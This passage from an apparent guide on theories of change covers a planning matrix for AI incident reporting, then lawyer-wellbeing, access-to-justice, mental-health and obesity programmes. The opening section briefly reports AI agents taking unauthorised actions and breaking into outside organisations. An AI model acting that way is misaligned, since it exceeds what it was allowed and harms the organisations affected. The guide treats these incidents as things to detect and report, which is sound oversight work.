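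| Shared outcome | Developers | Outside evaluator | Government institute | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find incidents within 14 days | P | P | U | |
| 2. Report them within three days | P | | U | |
| 3. Establish the cause | U | U | P | U |
| 4. Warn every exposed developer | U | | | |
| 5. Check and correct | P | | | U |
| 6. Put the correction in the standard | U | U | | P |

The fourth row has no P. Developers are counting on a warning that nobody has agreed to send, and each organisation that could send it has a reasonable excuse. The first developer has told the institute, the evaluator has promised its clients confidentiality, and the institute publishes only once a year. Yet the programme exists to get lessons from one developer to another. In July 2026 Irregular did warn its other clients, but a developer that used a different contractor could not have relied on that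 warning.

The partners can fill the gap in two ways. Developers can add a clause to their contracts that lets an evaluator tell every client about a shared fault within two days, without naming the client where it appeared. Participants in NIST's workshop also saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. For incidents that don't involve a shared contractor, the institute can send the warning itself. Both then get a P in the fourth row, with a note of which cases each one covers.

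A warning can cause legal trouble for the developer that receives it. If the developer checks its records and finds the same fault, it may then know enough to start New York's 72-hour reporting period. Some companies might therefore prefer not to receive warnings. The NIST slides caution against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, so the partners should ask regulators in advance how they will treat a company that searches its records because of a warning.

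The quantities need checking too. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and thinks the true number is probably over 80. If 80 reports arrived every four months and each took ten working days to analyse, the institute would need about 11 full-time analysts. Including near-misses could multiply that workload several times. The institute will have to sort reports by seriousness on the day they arrive, or it will miss its ten-day deadline for the most serious ones.

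The same executive complains that the federal guidance is written for organisations that train or test agents and ignores the organisations that agents break into. His company sells security, but he has a point, and the matrix has the same fault. Services Australia would have no column, although it needed the report more urgently than any developer did. The partners should add a column for affected organisations, with a U in the second row, and invite one of these organisations to the next meeting.

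### Indicators and revision triggers

The number of reports is a poor indicator, because it rises both when incidents become more common and when developers become more honest. These are more informative:

| Outcome | Indicator | Revise the theory if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find | Share of harmless planted events that developers notice within 14 days | They miss more than three in ten |
| 2. Report | Incidents that come to light through a victim or a journalist first | This happens twice in a year |
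| 3. Analyse | Share of serious reports with a known cause after ten days | It is below half after six months |
| 4. Warn | Exposed developers that got the warning on time | Any of them hears from the news instead |
| 5. Correct | Share of warned developers that can show what they checked and changed | Fewer than half act on three warnings in a row |
| 6. Standardise | Months from a known cause to a published change | Nothing has changed after a year |

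The trigger for outcome 5 would require the biggest revision, because the partners would then need someone who can give developers a reason to act, such as a regulator or the insurer the partners left out.

The partners also need to know whether the chain as a whole is improving. They could follow the first ten serious incidents and count how many led every exposed developer to correct the fault within 60 days. If the chance of success for each incident were still 7 per cent, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing three or more successes. That figure would be about 20 per cent with the law alone, which raises the chance for each incident to 16 per cent, and 83 per cent with the full programme. Three successes would therefore be good evidence that something had improved, but much weaker evidence that the programme had added anything to the law. To find out whether it had,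 the partners would have to check in individual cases whether the warning prompted the correction.

Two legal changes warrant a review of the shared theory, whatever the indicators show. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and by April the partners should know whether the reports contain anything useful. Australia's legislation, also due in 2027, may define an incident differently. A developer that must follow several definitions will probably build its procedures around the strictest deadline and the narrowest reading, so the theory may need a new outcome about common definitions.

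### The case for passing the law first

Someone who wanted only the law could make a good argument from the same numbers. Reporting is the weakest step, at 0.4. Adding 0.1 to it raises the chance of success by 1.75 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for analysis or changed practice and 1.0 for detection. Without a law, raising analysis to 0.8 and changed practice to 0.7 would take difficult improvements across several organisations, and would bring the chance of success to just under 16 per cent, about the same as with the law alone.

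The order also matters, because an institute can't analyse reports it doesn't have, and money spent on analysts before the law passes is partly wasted. A law covers companies that would not report voluntarily, and it removes the disadvantage of being the only one to report. OpenAI has told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which suggests that at least one developer would accept it. The reports would also replace the invented probabilities with real ones, so anyone who still wanted a programme could design it for the steps that actually fail. By then, seven or eight organisations trying to agree on a shared theory might still not have done so.

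A single law can also cover more than reporting. GovAI recommends that reporting rules include near-misses and incidents during training and testing, specify which records developers must keep, and require independent investigation of serious cases. The rules should also require developers to fix failures and share the lessons. GovAI also suggests trying "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Australia is leaning the same way. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties.

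The main weakness of the argument is that a reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident gives the company no reason to look for incidents, and may give it a reason not to. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took longer to notice the incident than to report it afterwards. To fix this, a law would have to require regular searches of the records, and legislators would need developers and evaluators to tell them what a reasonable search involves. A definition that turns out to be too narrow is also slow to amend. California's law had been in force for about six months when the Hugging Face attack happened, and it did not cover the attack.

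On balance, the law should come first where none exists, provided that its drafters consult the people who will have to send, read and use the reports. In Australia, that means consulting them before writing the 2027 bill. Legislators in New York and California have already acted, so a funder there would do more good by paying for analysts and for a reliable way to warn other developers.

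## The record in law

In April 2025 the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner (VLSB+C), which regulates lawyers in the Australian state of Victoria, launched a system-level theory of change for lawyers' wellbeing. VLSB+C licenses lawyers and takes action against misconduct, but it does not set their workloads, court deadlines or clients' expectations. Its *Systems Theory of Change for Lawyer Wellbeing* (2025) reports that around 30 per cent of lawyers had elevated levels of distress and 29 per cent intended to leave their employer within a year. VLSB+C had concluded that helping individual lawyers become more resilient would not be enough.

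### From 1,124 answers to 34 outcomes

VLSB+C hired First Person Consulting, which began with a System Effects survey. In this type of survey, each respondent works alone to map the causes of a problem. Respondents were asked what contributes to lawyers' poor wellbeing, and then what causes those things. *Systems Theory of Change for Lawyer Wellbeing Project* (Healey, 2024) reports that 1,124 people took part and named more than 8,850 factors. VLSB+C gives the number of factors as more than 5,000 and does not explain the difference. The consultants merged the factors into 45 drivers with 1,017 links.

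Next, 40 people drafted outcomes in online workshops. The consultants revised the draft with sector representatives, then invited comments from the whole sector in a second survey.

The finished framework has four levels of drivers: individual (felt internally by a lawyer), interpersonal (arising when people deal with one another), organisation (arising within a workplace) and sector (spanning many workplaces). The table lists the drivers that VLSB+C calls most influential at each level, with one outcome for each period.

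| Level | Most influential drivers | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Poor work-life balance, high stress | Lawyers understand how wellbeing affects their work | They have time for interests outside work | They see looking after themselves as one of their duties |
| Interpersonal | Clients with unrealistic expectations, lack of collegiality | Lawyers get support to develop skills for dealing with diverse clients | Clients understand the basics of legal process | Lawyers feel respected by the people they deal with |
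| Organisation | High workloads, managers' capability, workplace culture | Leaders take responsibility for reasonable workloads | Leaders are better at managing workloads | Processes for managing workloads work consistently |
| Sector | Perfectionism, deadlines, the role of the regulator | Professional development treats "soft skills" as critical | The legal system prefers meaningful schedules to arbitrary deadlines | It promotes high standards instead of perfection |

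VLSB+C describes the framework's 34 outcomes as interrelated, but the framework doesn't specify which depend on which, what has to be true for one to lead to the next, or who is responsible for each. It is therefore closer to an agreed list of goals than to a full theory of change.

### Following workloads through the framework

High workloads were the most influential driver in the survey, so they are a good test. In the short term, leaders take responsibility for keeping workloads reasonable, and in the medium term they get better at it. In the long term, firms have processes that work consistently and have adopted alternatives to billable hours (the hours a lawyer charges to clients) as a measure of performance. More sensible deadlines and a "right to disconnect" from work, both medium-term outcomes at the sector level, should also help.

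This sequence deals with only some of the causes respondents gave. They blamed billing targets and deadlines, but also shortages of lawyers and administrative staff. The framework's description of the problem mentions underfunding, yet none of the 34 outcomes is about more money, more staff or fewer cases. The manager of an underfunded community legal centre could take full responsibility for workloads and still have to choose between overworking her lawyers and turning clients away.

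A commercial firm has a different difficulty, because cutting lawyers' hours can reduce its income. Suppose ten lawyers each bill 1,500 hours a year at $300 an hour. If the firm cuts those hours by a tenth, it loses $450,000 a year in fees. It might recover some of this by charging fixed prices, or by keeping lawyers who would otherwise leave and need replacing. But the step from "leaders take responsibility" to "workloads are reasonable" depends on the firm's owners accepting whatever loss remains, and this assumption is not stated in the framework.

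VLSB+C's later *Wellbeing Guidelines for Legal Workplaces* (2025) gives more practical advice, sorting actions into good, better and best practice. A workload management system counts as "better" practice, so a firm can reach the first level without one, although it should already be assessing risks to its staff's mental health. That seems lenient, given that workload was the top driver in the survey.

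### Who answered and who drafted

VLSB+C advertised the survey on social media, on its website and by email. The 1,124 respondents equal about 4 per cent of the roughly 30,000 lawyers who renew their certificates each year, and people with strong feelings about the subject were probably more likely to answer. About 39 per cent said that working in law was bad for their wellbeing, and 36 per cent said it was good. But respondents were asked only about the causes of *poor* wellbeing, so the map can't show what the second group has that the first lacks, which may have included some of the best ideas for improvement.

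Most of the people involved in the framework described causes or commented on a draft. Far fewer chose the outcomes, and only 40 attended the workshops where the drafting began. In VLSB+C's *Commissioner's message*, the regulator's chief executive credits "thousands of people" with designing the framework, which is generous.

VLSB+C's workshops were to be held among peers, with law students, for example, meeting only other law students. This makes it easier for junior lawyers to complain about partners, but the partners don't hear the complaints and can't explain why they set their targets. Clients were left out because the workshops were for people within the legal system. Yet clients with unrealistic expectations were the second most influential driver overall, and one outcome depends on clients learning how legal cases work. Someone should have asked a few clients what they expect from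 a lawyer and where those expectations came from.

### What the count of links can show

Each of the 45 drivers could affect the 44 others and wellbeing, which makes 2,025 possible links. Respondents drew 1,017 of them, about half. The existence of a link means very little, because one person out of 1,124 was enough to create it.

Healey ranked the drivers by how often each one lies on the shortest route between two others, taking into account how many respondents had drawn each link. Workloads scored more than three times as high as the next driver. VLSB+C's *Systemic Drivers of Poor Lawyer Wellbeing* concludes from this kind of analysis that the research shows where "it is best to intervene in the legal system for the biggest impact". The survey can't show that, because it records only what respondents believe.

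The scores also depend on how the consultants merged the answers. They started with a list of drivers from six earlier reports. Two of them each coded a random sample of 20 responses, compared their work and added categories as they went. This is a sensible way to begin, but Healey doesn't report how often two coders put the same answer in the same category. The category "Intense workloads / long work hours / time demands" combines three complaints, which probably raises its score. Another combines a lack of boundaries with burnout, although burnout is part of the poor wellbeing that the map is supposed to explain. Workloads led by so much that they would probably stay near the top if the consultants split the category, but the order of the drivers below them is less certain.

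Healey is mistaken in suggesting that the similar scores for workloads, poor managers and toxic culture at the organisation level point to a feedback loop between them. Two drivers can have the same score without affecting each other. He could have checked for a loop by following the arrows in the survey data.

A later study by the Legal Services Research Centre (2026) gives better evidence on workloads. The centre surveyed more than 1,500 lawyers about their working conditions and used validated questionnaires to measure distress and burnout risk. VLSB+C's *New research shows that workplace conditions are critical to wellbeing* (2026) lists the five conditions with the strongest independent links to wellbeing: workload, unfair pay, incivility, sexual harassment and conflicts with professional obligations. Workload appears in both studies, which makes it a safer choice for a funder. Conflicts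 with professional obligations, such as pressure from an employer to act unethically, have no obvious counterpart among the 45 drivers, so a planner who relied on the map alone might have missed them. The new study surveyed lawyers only once, so distressed lawyers may also be more likely to describe their workload as heavy.

### A regulator among the drivers

Respondents named VLSB+C, the regulator that commissioned the survey, as part of the problem. "Role of the regulator", a category that includes paperwork and the cost of practising, ranked second among the 15 sector drivers.

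VLSB+C deserves credit for publishing this finding, and it had made it easier for respondents to be frank by letting only the consultants see individual answers. But the outcomes reflect the finding only weakly. The only outcome that names VLSB+C has "cross-sectoral organisations" implementing "responses and supports to improve lawyer wellbeing". A regulator could achieve this by publishing a guide, without changing its paperwork. A more direct outcome would have been "lawyers spend less time on regulatory paperwork", with a target in hours.

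VLSB+C accepts in its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) that the way it regulates affects how lawyers cope at work, and says it is reviewing its processes. It has not published the findings. By August 2026 it was testing its online forms with lawyers to find where they had trouble. This may help, but VLSB+C did not present it as part of the review.

If a convener in this position leaves itself out of the plan, the plan will lack credibility, but if it includes itself, it has to judge its own progress. It could let an outside body write the outcomes that concern it and report on them each year. VLSB+C also launched the research centre that will measure lawyers' wellbeing, so an outside check would be useful there too.

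### What organisations did with it

VLSB+C asked very little of the sector. Its *How you can be part of the change* invites organisations to share what they already do, select "one or two outcomes" within their control, define some actions, and put up a poster. The framework says they should also record how their activities contribute to particular outcomes.

Asking for one or two outcomes is a good way to get busy people started, but it lets every organisation pick the easy ones. A managing partner will probably find it easier to encourage debriefs after difficult cases than to replace billable hours. VLSB+C has not published which organisations chose which outcomes, so outsiders can't tell which of the 34 nobody chose. Organisations also weren't asked what they need from one another. A firm that wanted to reduce its lawyers' hours would need courts to set workable deadlines and clients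 to accept a reply the next morning, and it can't arrange either by itself.

No organisation appears to have published its own theory of change based on the framework. The closest example comes from the Victorian Bar, the professional association for barristers, who specialise in arguing cases in court. It collaborated on a follow-up survey in September 2025 to help it set priorities for a multi-year wellbeing strategy. *Experiences of Systemic Drivers of Wellbeing Amongst Barristers* (Healey, 2026) reports that 376 of the state's 2,279 barristers took part. The survey covered 42 of the 45 drivers, omitting three, such as staff retention, that did not apply to barristers.

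The answers show why a shared theory needs local versions. Fifty-one per cent of barristers thought working in law was good for their wellbeing, compared with 36 per cent of the other lawyers in the first survey. Only 11 per cent of barristers strongly agreed that clients with unrealistic expectations were a problem, perhaps because another lawyer usually stands between a barrister and the client. Many had no opinion on the regulator's role.

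The survey also separated what barristers experience from what they want to change. About a third strongly agreed that perfectionism affected them, and about a third said the same of difficult or complex work. When they chose priorities for change, 21 per cent picked perfectionism and only 9 per cent picked difficult work. Healey takes this to mean that barristers accept hard cases as part of the job. The first survey had no such question, so its ranking may include drivers that few lawyers would want removed.

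### Results since April 2025

There is no published evidence so far that the framework has improved lawyers' wellbeing, and no figure for how many organisations use it. VLSB+C has issued the workplace guidelines and advice on reflective practice, and it says it is aligning its wellbeing funding with the framework. It is also running four pilot projects, on workload, debriefing and reflective practice, individual wellbeing, and client expectations, and has promised to share the evaluations (*Lawyer Wellbeing Systems Theory of Change*). In August 2026, it was still inviting lawyers to take part in the pilots (*Commissioner Update*, 2026).

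The framework put elevated distress at around 30 per cent of lawyers, while the later study found distress in more than half, with 53 per cent at risk of burnout. These figures come from different surveys, which may have set different thresholds for distress, so they can't show whether distress has risen or fallen.

VLSB+C plans to use its Lawyer Census as an annual measure, which will at least allow comparison between years. If about 1,500 lawyers answer each time, and they are a fair sample, the share at risk of burnout would have to change by roughly 3.6 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even a larger fall would not establish the cause, because Victoria has also introduced workplace safety regulations on psychological health, which could reduce distress even in law firms unaware of the framework.

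VLSB+C could learn more from the pilots. If 20 firms joined the workload pilot and VLSB+C compared their lawyers' hours with those in 20 similar firms, it would learn whether leaders who take responsibility for workloads reduce them. The census measures distress and burnout, which come at the end of the chain, and VLSB+C left measures for the 34 outcomes to a later step. Without those measures, VLSB+C could not tell from a disappointing census result whether firms had ignored the framework or followed it without effect.

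### Lawyers who had never been asked

Elsewhere in the law, theories of change seem to be rare. Stanford Law School's *Why the Access to Justice Field Needs Better Theories of Change* draws on interviews in early 2023 with eleven people who worked on civil justice, including legal aid lawyers, funders and court reformers. Their field tries to help people who can't afford a lawyer with problems such as eviction or debt. Few of the interviewees had ever been asked for a theory of change. One called this "a huge weakness of how we do our work" and said that even junior staff in international development know how to write one.

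The interviewees then rated nine broad strategies for their chance of producing lasting change. Educating leaders about good practice came last, with an average of 4.2 out of 7, although the field does this by default through conferences and reports. Interviewees thought it necessary but far from sufficient. Litigation scored 5.4. Social movements came first at 6.2, but interviewees also considered them the hardest to build.

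These ratings are opinions from a very small group. If one person had changed a score by three points, the average would have shifted by almost 0.3, so the order of the middle strategies means little. The low rating for education is more informative because the interviewees agreed on it unusually closely. It is also a warning for Victoria, where much of the work so far has been guidelines, newsletters, training and posters. Unlike most reformers, VLSB+C has power over the people it wants to influence, but the framework relies on their goodwill.

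Stanford Law School recommends that funders require a theory of change in grant applications and ask how a project will lead other institutions to adopt its methods. Asking about adoption is the better idea. Chapman and colleagues found that research hubs whose funder required a theory of change often lacked the staff to do it well, and a legal aid office with a long queue of clients is unlikely to have more time. A direct question such as "Which court will pay for this when the grant ends, and has it agreed?" would take an afternoon to answer, and the funder might learn more from the answer than from a diagram.

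The interviews also help explain why a shared theory is hard to agree on in this field. Projects tend to depend on one enthusiastic person and collapse when that person leaves. Courts can resist outside pressure by invoking their independence, and reformers who need a court's cooperation are reluctant to criticise it. Organisations, funding and legal authority are scattered across many jurisdictions, and there are no agreed measures of success.

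### One organisation's theory

A single organisation can avoid many of these difficulties. *Our theory of change*, by Justice Connect, an Australian charity that provides free legal help, lists five activities, 11 changes that should follow, and four final impacts, with a diagram of the links between them. For example, the charity produces self-help resources to help people deal with legal problems themselves. More problems are then prevented or resolved, which improves people's wellbeing.

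Unlike the Victorian framework, this plan begins with the charity's own work, so staff can find what they do on the diagram and see what it is for. The charity can also revise the plan without consulting 30,000 lawyers. But several of the intended changes depend on other people, such as "more decision makers" giving priority to the best solutions. The plan lists work with those decision makers as "strategic engagement" but doesn't explain what would persuade a minister with no money to spend.

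The two theories also share an outcome. Justice Connect wants more people to understand the law and the legal system, and the Victorian framework includes clients understanding the basics of legal process. The charity could therefore name the shared outcome at the end of its own chain, and law firms could give its plain-language guides to new clients. Someone would first have to check that the guides suit those clients, because a tenant facing eviction and a company director who expects lawyers to answer at midnight probably misunderstand different things about lawyers.

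## The record in health

Health researchers often measure what happens to the people a programme is meant to help, not only whether partners liked the planning. But three claims need separate evidence: that using a theory of change improved the plan, that the programme improved people's health, and that using a theory of change caused that improvement in health. Patients may get better because a programme has money, medicines and trained staff, all of which it could have had without a theory of change.

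### PRIME's six maps

The Programme for Improving Mental Health Care (PRIME) aimed to add mental health care to ordinary clinics in one district each in Ethiopia, India, Nepal, South Africa and Uganda. Work began in May 2011 with money from DFID, according to the programme's founding paper, *PRIME*. The districts had very few specialists. Sodo in Ethiopia had none for 165,000 people, and Chitwan in Nepal had two psychiatrists for about 575,000. General health workers would have to recognise and treat depression, alcohol use disorder, psychosis and, in three of the countries, epilepsy.

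*Planning and evaluating mental health services in low- and middle-income countries* (Breuer, De Silva and colleagues, 2016) describes how PRIME produced one general theory of change and five district ones. Fifteen members of the programme drafted the general theory at a workshop in India in late 2011. The country teams then held 13 workshops, typically with about 15 officials, managers, clinicians and others, and drew up a theory for each district. The researchers then checked the general theory against the district ones and added anything important that was missing.

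PRIME divided its theories by place, not by organisation. Each district map shows what managers, clinics and community workers must achieve together, so it is a small system-level theory of change. The outcomes run from political approval, through money, medicines and training, to finding people with mental disorders, treating them and improving their lives. They also sit at three levels of the health system:

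| Level | An outcome on the general map | How PRIME planned to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Health service management | Clinics have essential medicines | Medicines are available at all clinics 95 per cent of the time |
| Clinics | Staff identify people with mental disorders | Share of patients with depression or alcohol problems whom staff correctly diagnose |
| Community | People are willing to seek treatment | More people seek help, and they come earlier |

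The general map also has a "ceiling of accountability", a line above which PRIME did not hold itself responsible for outcomes. PRIME held itself responsible for better health among the patients it treated, but not among everyone in the district with a mental disorder, because that would require the services to spread much further.

### How the maps shaped the plans

The workshops produced some specific changes. In Nepal, district staff explained that clinics often ran out of psychiatric medicines. At a later workshop, national officials agreed to supply them in the programme's area and suggested holding extra stock and setting up emergency purchasing. South Africa had a fairly reliable supply, so its team listed medicines as an assumption instead of an outcome. The Nepalese team added school-based support for adolescents with depression, and the Indian workshop recommended a dedicated unit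 to coordinate mental health services.

The districts also reached the same outcome in different ways. For continuing care, South Africa used rehabilitation groups, Ethiopia planned individual rehabilitation in the community, and Nepal used community counsellors.

Breuer, De Silva and colleagues (2014) report in *Using workshops to develop theories of change* that, because health services are hierarchical, junior staff would not speak in front of senior officials. At one Indian workshop, four officials gave the opening speeches, and the discussion began only after they had left. To avoid this problem, some countries held separate workshops for national officials and district staff.

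Only three of the 13 workshops included people who used mental health services, partly because hardly any services existed. Researchers supplied most of the evidence and indicators themselves. The facilitators spent little time on assumptions, which they thought might be too complex for some participants. That was probably a mistake, because a nurse may know that trained colleagues keep getting transferred even if he or she can't follow a diagram.

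This is fair evidence that the method improved the plans, but it comes from interviews with nine facilitators, some of whom also wrote the paper. According to *Delivering a complex mental health intervention in low-resource settings*, the Indian plan drew on a study of the district, interviews and a pilot at one health centre, as well as the workshops. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the plan would have been the same without the map.

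### What happened to the patients

PRIME used its general map to decide what to measure. *Evaluation of district mental healthcare plans* describes four kinds of study: community surveys to see whether people sought care, clinic surveys to see whether staff recognised disorders, follow-up of treated patients, and case studies of how each district carried out its plan.

*Community-, facility-, and individual-level outcomes of a district mental healthcare plan* (Jordans, Luitel and colleagues, 2019) reports the Nepalese results. In ten clinics, researchers screened patients with questionnaires and then checked whether health workers made the diagnosis and started at least minimally adequate treatment. The figures in the third and sixth rows are the product of the two percentages above them.

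| Patients who screened positive in Nepal | Before | After 6 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression: diagnosed | 8.9% | 24.6% | 19.2% |
| Of those, adequately treated | – | 93.9% | 66.7% |
| Both | – | 23% | 13% |
| Alcohol use disorder: diagnosed | 1.1% | 60.0% | 12.1% |
| Of those, adequately treated | – | 95.1% | 75.0% |
| Both | – | 57% | 9% |

Most of the gain for alcohol had disappeared within two years. The general map assumed that trained staff would stay or that somebody would train their replacements, but clinics in Nepal were known for moving staff around. This may explain the decline, though the survey alone can't confirm it.

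The low figures for depression are less bad than they look. In Nepalese clinics the screening questionnaire flags 94 per cent of people with depression, but also 20 per cent of people without it. If one patient in ten were depressed, only about a third of those who screened positive would have depression. A health worker who made no mistakes would then appear to have missed depression in the other two-thirds.

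After a year, treated patients' depression scores had fallen by an average of 7.2 points on a 27-point scale, and symptoms of psychosis and alcohol use disorder had also fallen. But there was no comparison group, and *Management of Depression in Chronic Care Patients Using a Task-Sharing Approach* cites an estimate that about a third of people with depression recover without treatment. People also tend to seek help when they feel worst, so some improvement is likely whatever the clinic does.

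Clinic records suggested that the share of people with depression who reached care rose from zero to 12 per cent, while the community survey found no significant change. These results are compatible, because Jordans and colleagues designed the survey to detect a rise from 5 to 25 per cent, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

In India, PRIME had a comparison group but ran a smaller programme than planned. Shidhaye, Baron and colleagues (2019) explain in *Community, facility and individual level impact of integrating mental health screening* that PRIME meant to cover a whole district of 1.3 million people, but met too many obstacles and settled for three health centres serving about 269,000. A guiding principle of the general map was that existing staff would provide the services, but in India PRIME employed six case managers to screen and counsel patients.

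Of the treated patients with depression, 56 per cent recovered, compared with 28 per cent of the comparison group, but the treated patients' ability to function in daily life improved no more than the comparison group's. *Impact of district mental health care plans on symptom severity and functioning* explains that the comparison group consisted of people who had screened positive but whom clinicians had not diagnosed. These people may have differed from the treated patients in ways that affected their recovery.

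The programme did not get more people to seek treatment. The share of people with depression who sought it was 14.8 per cent before the programme and 10.5 per cent afterwards. Even if all of those 10.5 per cent had received PRIME's care, and that care had caused the whole difference in recovery, only about three more people in every 100 with depression would have recovered. The main limit was how few people the programme reached, so improving the treatment further would have done little for the district. Shidhaye and colleagues conclude that coverage is unlikely to change much without more community health workers.

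A promising result in South Africa weakened under a harder test. *Evaluation of a collaborative care model for integrated primary care* followed 373 patients with symptoms of depression in four clinics. Patients whom nurses referred for treatment did significantly better than those not referred, according to *Evaluating the role of levels of exposure*. When another province adopted the model, referred patients were doing better than the others after three months but not after nine.

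*Collaborative care for the detection and management of depression* describes a trial in which PRIME's researchers then randomly assigned 20 clinics, with about 1,000 patients who had both high blood pressure and symptoms of depression, either to the programme or to a comparison group. The trial found no significant difference in depression after six months, and few patients in the programme's clinics had received the counselling. Including "patients receive treatment for the required duration" as an outcome on a map does not ensure that they receive it.

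The effect on costs also varied. *Health service costs and their association with functional impairment* (Chisholm, Garman and colleagues, 2020) covers roughly 2,000 patients in the five countries. A year after treatment began, service costs and patients' own spending were lower in Ethiopia, South Africa and Uganda but higher in India and Nepal. Higher costs are not necessarily a bad sign where people previously received no care.

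PRIME improved care for some patients, and there is modest evidence that they recovered because of it. The results can't show that the theory of change was responsible, because no district built the same services without one. The best argument for the method is that PRIME used it to decide what to measure. If the Indian team had followed only the patients it treated, it would have reported a success and missed that most people with depression never sought care.

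Newer programmes still use the method. *Co-creating systems change for mental health* (Adewuya, Ola and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effort in Lagos, Nigeria, which took 18 months and involved three workshops, 36 consultations and more than 150 participants. That is a lot of time and effort for a method whose effect on patients nobody has measured separately.

### Theories that leave out the assumptions

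PRIME documented its method unusually well. In *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions*, Breuer, Lee and colleagues (2016) reviewed 62 papers on programmes ranging from malaria control to a walking group. They searched journals, funders' websites and other databases in late 2013, and two people checked whether each paper should be included.

Of the 62 papers, 49 described how somebody developed the theory and 49 described its use in evaluation, but only 18 described using it to design the programme. At least 12 theories were written after the programme had started, so they could not have shaped its original design. The 44 papers that displayed or described a theory tended to include the easier parts:

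| Part of the theory | Papers that included it, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Long-term change | 40 |
| Sequence of changes leading to it | 33 |
| Context | 24 |
| Assumptions | 7 |
| Indicators | 4 |
| Timeline | 4 |

A theory of change that states no assumptions is close to a logic model. Evaluators also made little use of their theories. Only four of the 62 papers identified a point where the theory failed, three reported unexpected consequences, and two used the theory to monitor a running programme. None used a theory alongside a randomised trial to explain the trial's result.

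Some programmes may have done this work and left it out of a short journal article, so the review is better evidence about reporting than about practice. Only one person extracted the data, and the review missed programmes that used the method under another name. Three of its four authors also worked on PRIME and favour the method, which makes their criticism more credible. The review also proposed a checklist for future papers.

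The review did not combine results on health, so it does not show whether programmes with a theory of change do better. It also covers nothing published after 2013. A 2019 review by Bagnall and colleagues looked at a related question, whether public health programmes that try to change whole systems are effective. Luna Pinzon, Stronks and colleagues (2022) report in *The ENCOMPASS framework* that most of the studies in the 2019 review had no strategy for evaluating changes in the system. They also report that few of the programmes had begun by treating the problem as the product of a system, so many "systems" programmes may have been ordinary programmes with several parts.

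### Obesity as a test

Obesity has many drivers, so it ought to suit plans that address many of them. In 2007 Foresight, a British government programme that studied long-term problems, published a map of 108 factors, from food production to individual psychology, and more than 300 links between them. The map helped persuade officials that no single department could solve the problem, and a strategy involving several departments followed in 2008.

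Adult obesity in England rose from about 24 per cent in 2007 to 28 per cent in 2019. The rise doesn't prove that the map was useless, since obesity might have risen faster without it, and governments carried out only some of what they proposed. Between 1992 and 2020, they published 14 obesity strategies containing 689 policies, few of which came with the details needed to put them into practice, such as a cost, a deadline and a responsible organisation.

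Controlled trials of community programmes provide a better test:

| Programme | Comparison | Result | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be Active Eat Well, Colac, Australia, 2003–06 | One town and a comparison area, about 1,800 children, not randomised | Children in Colac gained about 0.9 kg less | Three years later, overweight had fallen in both places |
| WHO STOPS, Victoria, Australia, 2015–19 | Ten communities, randomised, with about 1,800 to 2,400 children in each survey | Fewer overweight children after two years | No, the figure had risen again after four years |
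| Children's Healthy Living, Alaska, Hawaii and US Pacific islands, 2012–15 | 27 communities, about 8,400 children across two surveys, randomised | Overweight and obesity fell by about four percentage points relative to the comparison communities | The trial ended after two years |

The WHO STOPS trial came closest to the method in this guide. Residents and local leaders built causal loop diagrams of childhood obesity together and then chose their own actions. After four years, children in the communities that did this ate less takeaway food and reported a better quality of life, but there was no lasting benefit for their weight. With only five communities in each group, the trial could have missed a small effect.

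The Children's Healthy Living programme had better results on weight without relying on that kind of mapping. It targeted six behaviours, including sleep, screen time and sugary drinks, through training, local role models and changes to the children's surroundings. Acting on several drivers can reduce obesity for a while. It is still unknown whether mapping the drivers first makes success more likely, because the trials differed in budget, the children's ages and much else.

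Luna Pinzon and colleagues argue that randomised trials are poorly suited to this kind of programme, which has no fixed activities, no true control system and no outcomes specified in advance. The WHO STOPS trial suggests this is too pessimistic. Its communities were free to choose and change their activities, but the researchers had decided beforehand to weigh and measure the children. The trial could therefore show whether the whole approach had worked, though not which activity mattered.

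Luna Pinzon and colleagues developed their own framework for an Amsterdam programme for 10- to 14-year-olds in three poorer neighbourhoods. They recommend mapping the system before acting, then tracking changes at several levels. This should help explain a result, but in a single city it can't replace a comparison.

### North Karelia and the problem of falling death rates

In the early 1970s, men in North Karelia, a rural province of eastern Finland, had one of the highest rates of fatal heart disease in the world. Local leaders petitioned the government for help, and in 1972 a project began to reduce smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. Clinics, schools, the media, food companies and a national housewives' organisation took part. By 2006, deaths from heart disease among men aged 35 to 64 had fallen by about 85 per cent.

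In Finland as a whole, men's heart disease deaths had fallen by about 80 per cent. If North Karelia's deaths had fallen at the national rate, they would have dropped from roughly 670 a year per 100,000 men to 134. They actually dropped to about 100. In this comparison, living in North Karelia accounts for at most 34 of the 570 fewer deaths per 100,000. Heart disease deaths were also falling in other countries, such as the United States, which had no such national project.

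The project's defenders reply that the rest of Finland was a fair comparison only for the first five years. After that, the organisers took their methods nationwide, so the project may have contributed to the national fall. Some evidence supports this, since smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure fell further in North Karelia than in the neighbouring province of Kuopio during those five years. But two provinces can differ for many reasons, and Finns everywhere were changing what they ate and getting better medical treatment.

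The North Karelia project probably improved people's health, although nobody can say by how much. It is weak evidence for the value of theories of change. The organisers had a clear idea of how their work would reduce heart disease, but the project began two decades before theories of change became a popular planning method, and no similar province tried the same measures without a theory.

Other broad programmes did worse when researchers used more comparison areas. The Community Intervention Trial for Smoking Cessation (COMMIT) matched 11 pairs of towns and cities in the United States and Canada, and randomly picked one of each pair for a four-year campaign. The campaign worked through doctors, employers, the media and local organisations, and mainly aimed to help heavy smokers quit. About 18.0 per cent of heavy smokers quit in the places with the campaign, compared with 18.7 per cent in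 the others. There was a small but real gain among lighter smokers, of whom 30.6 per cent quit with the campaign and 27.5 per cent without it.

The campaign's planners had addressed several drivers of smoking at once, involved local people and chosen sensible activities. But heavy smokers are strongly addicted, and people in the comparison towns were also hearing a lot about the dangers of smoking. A lucky choice of a single pair of towns could have made the campaign look very successful.

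### Testing the planning method itself

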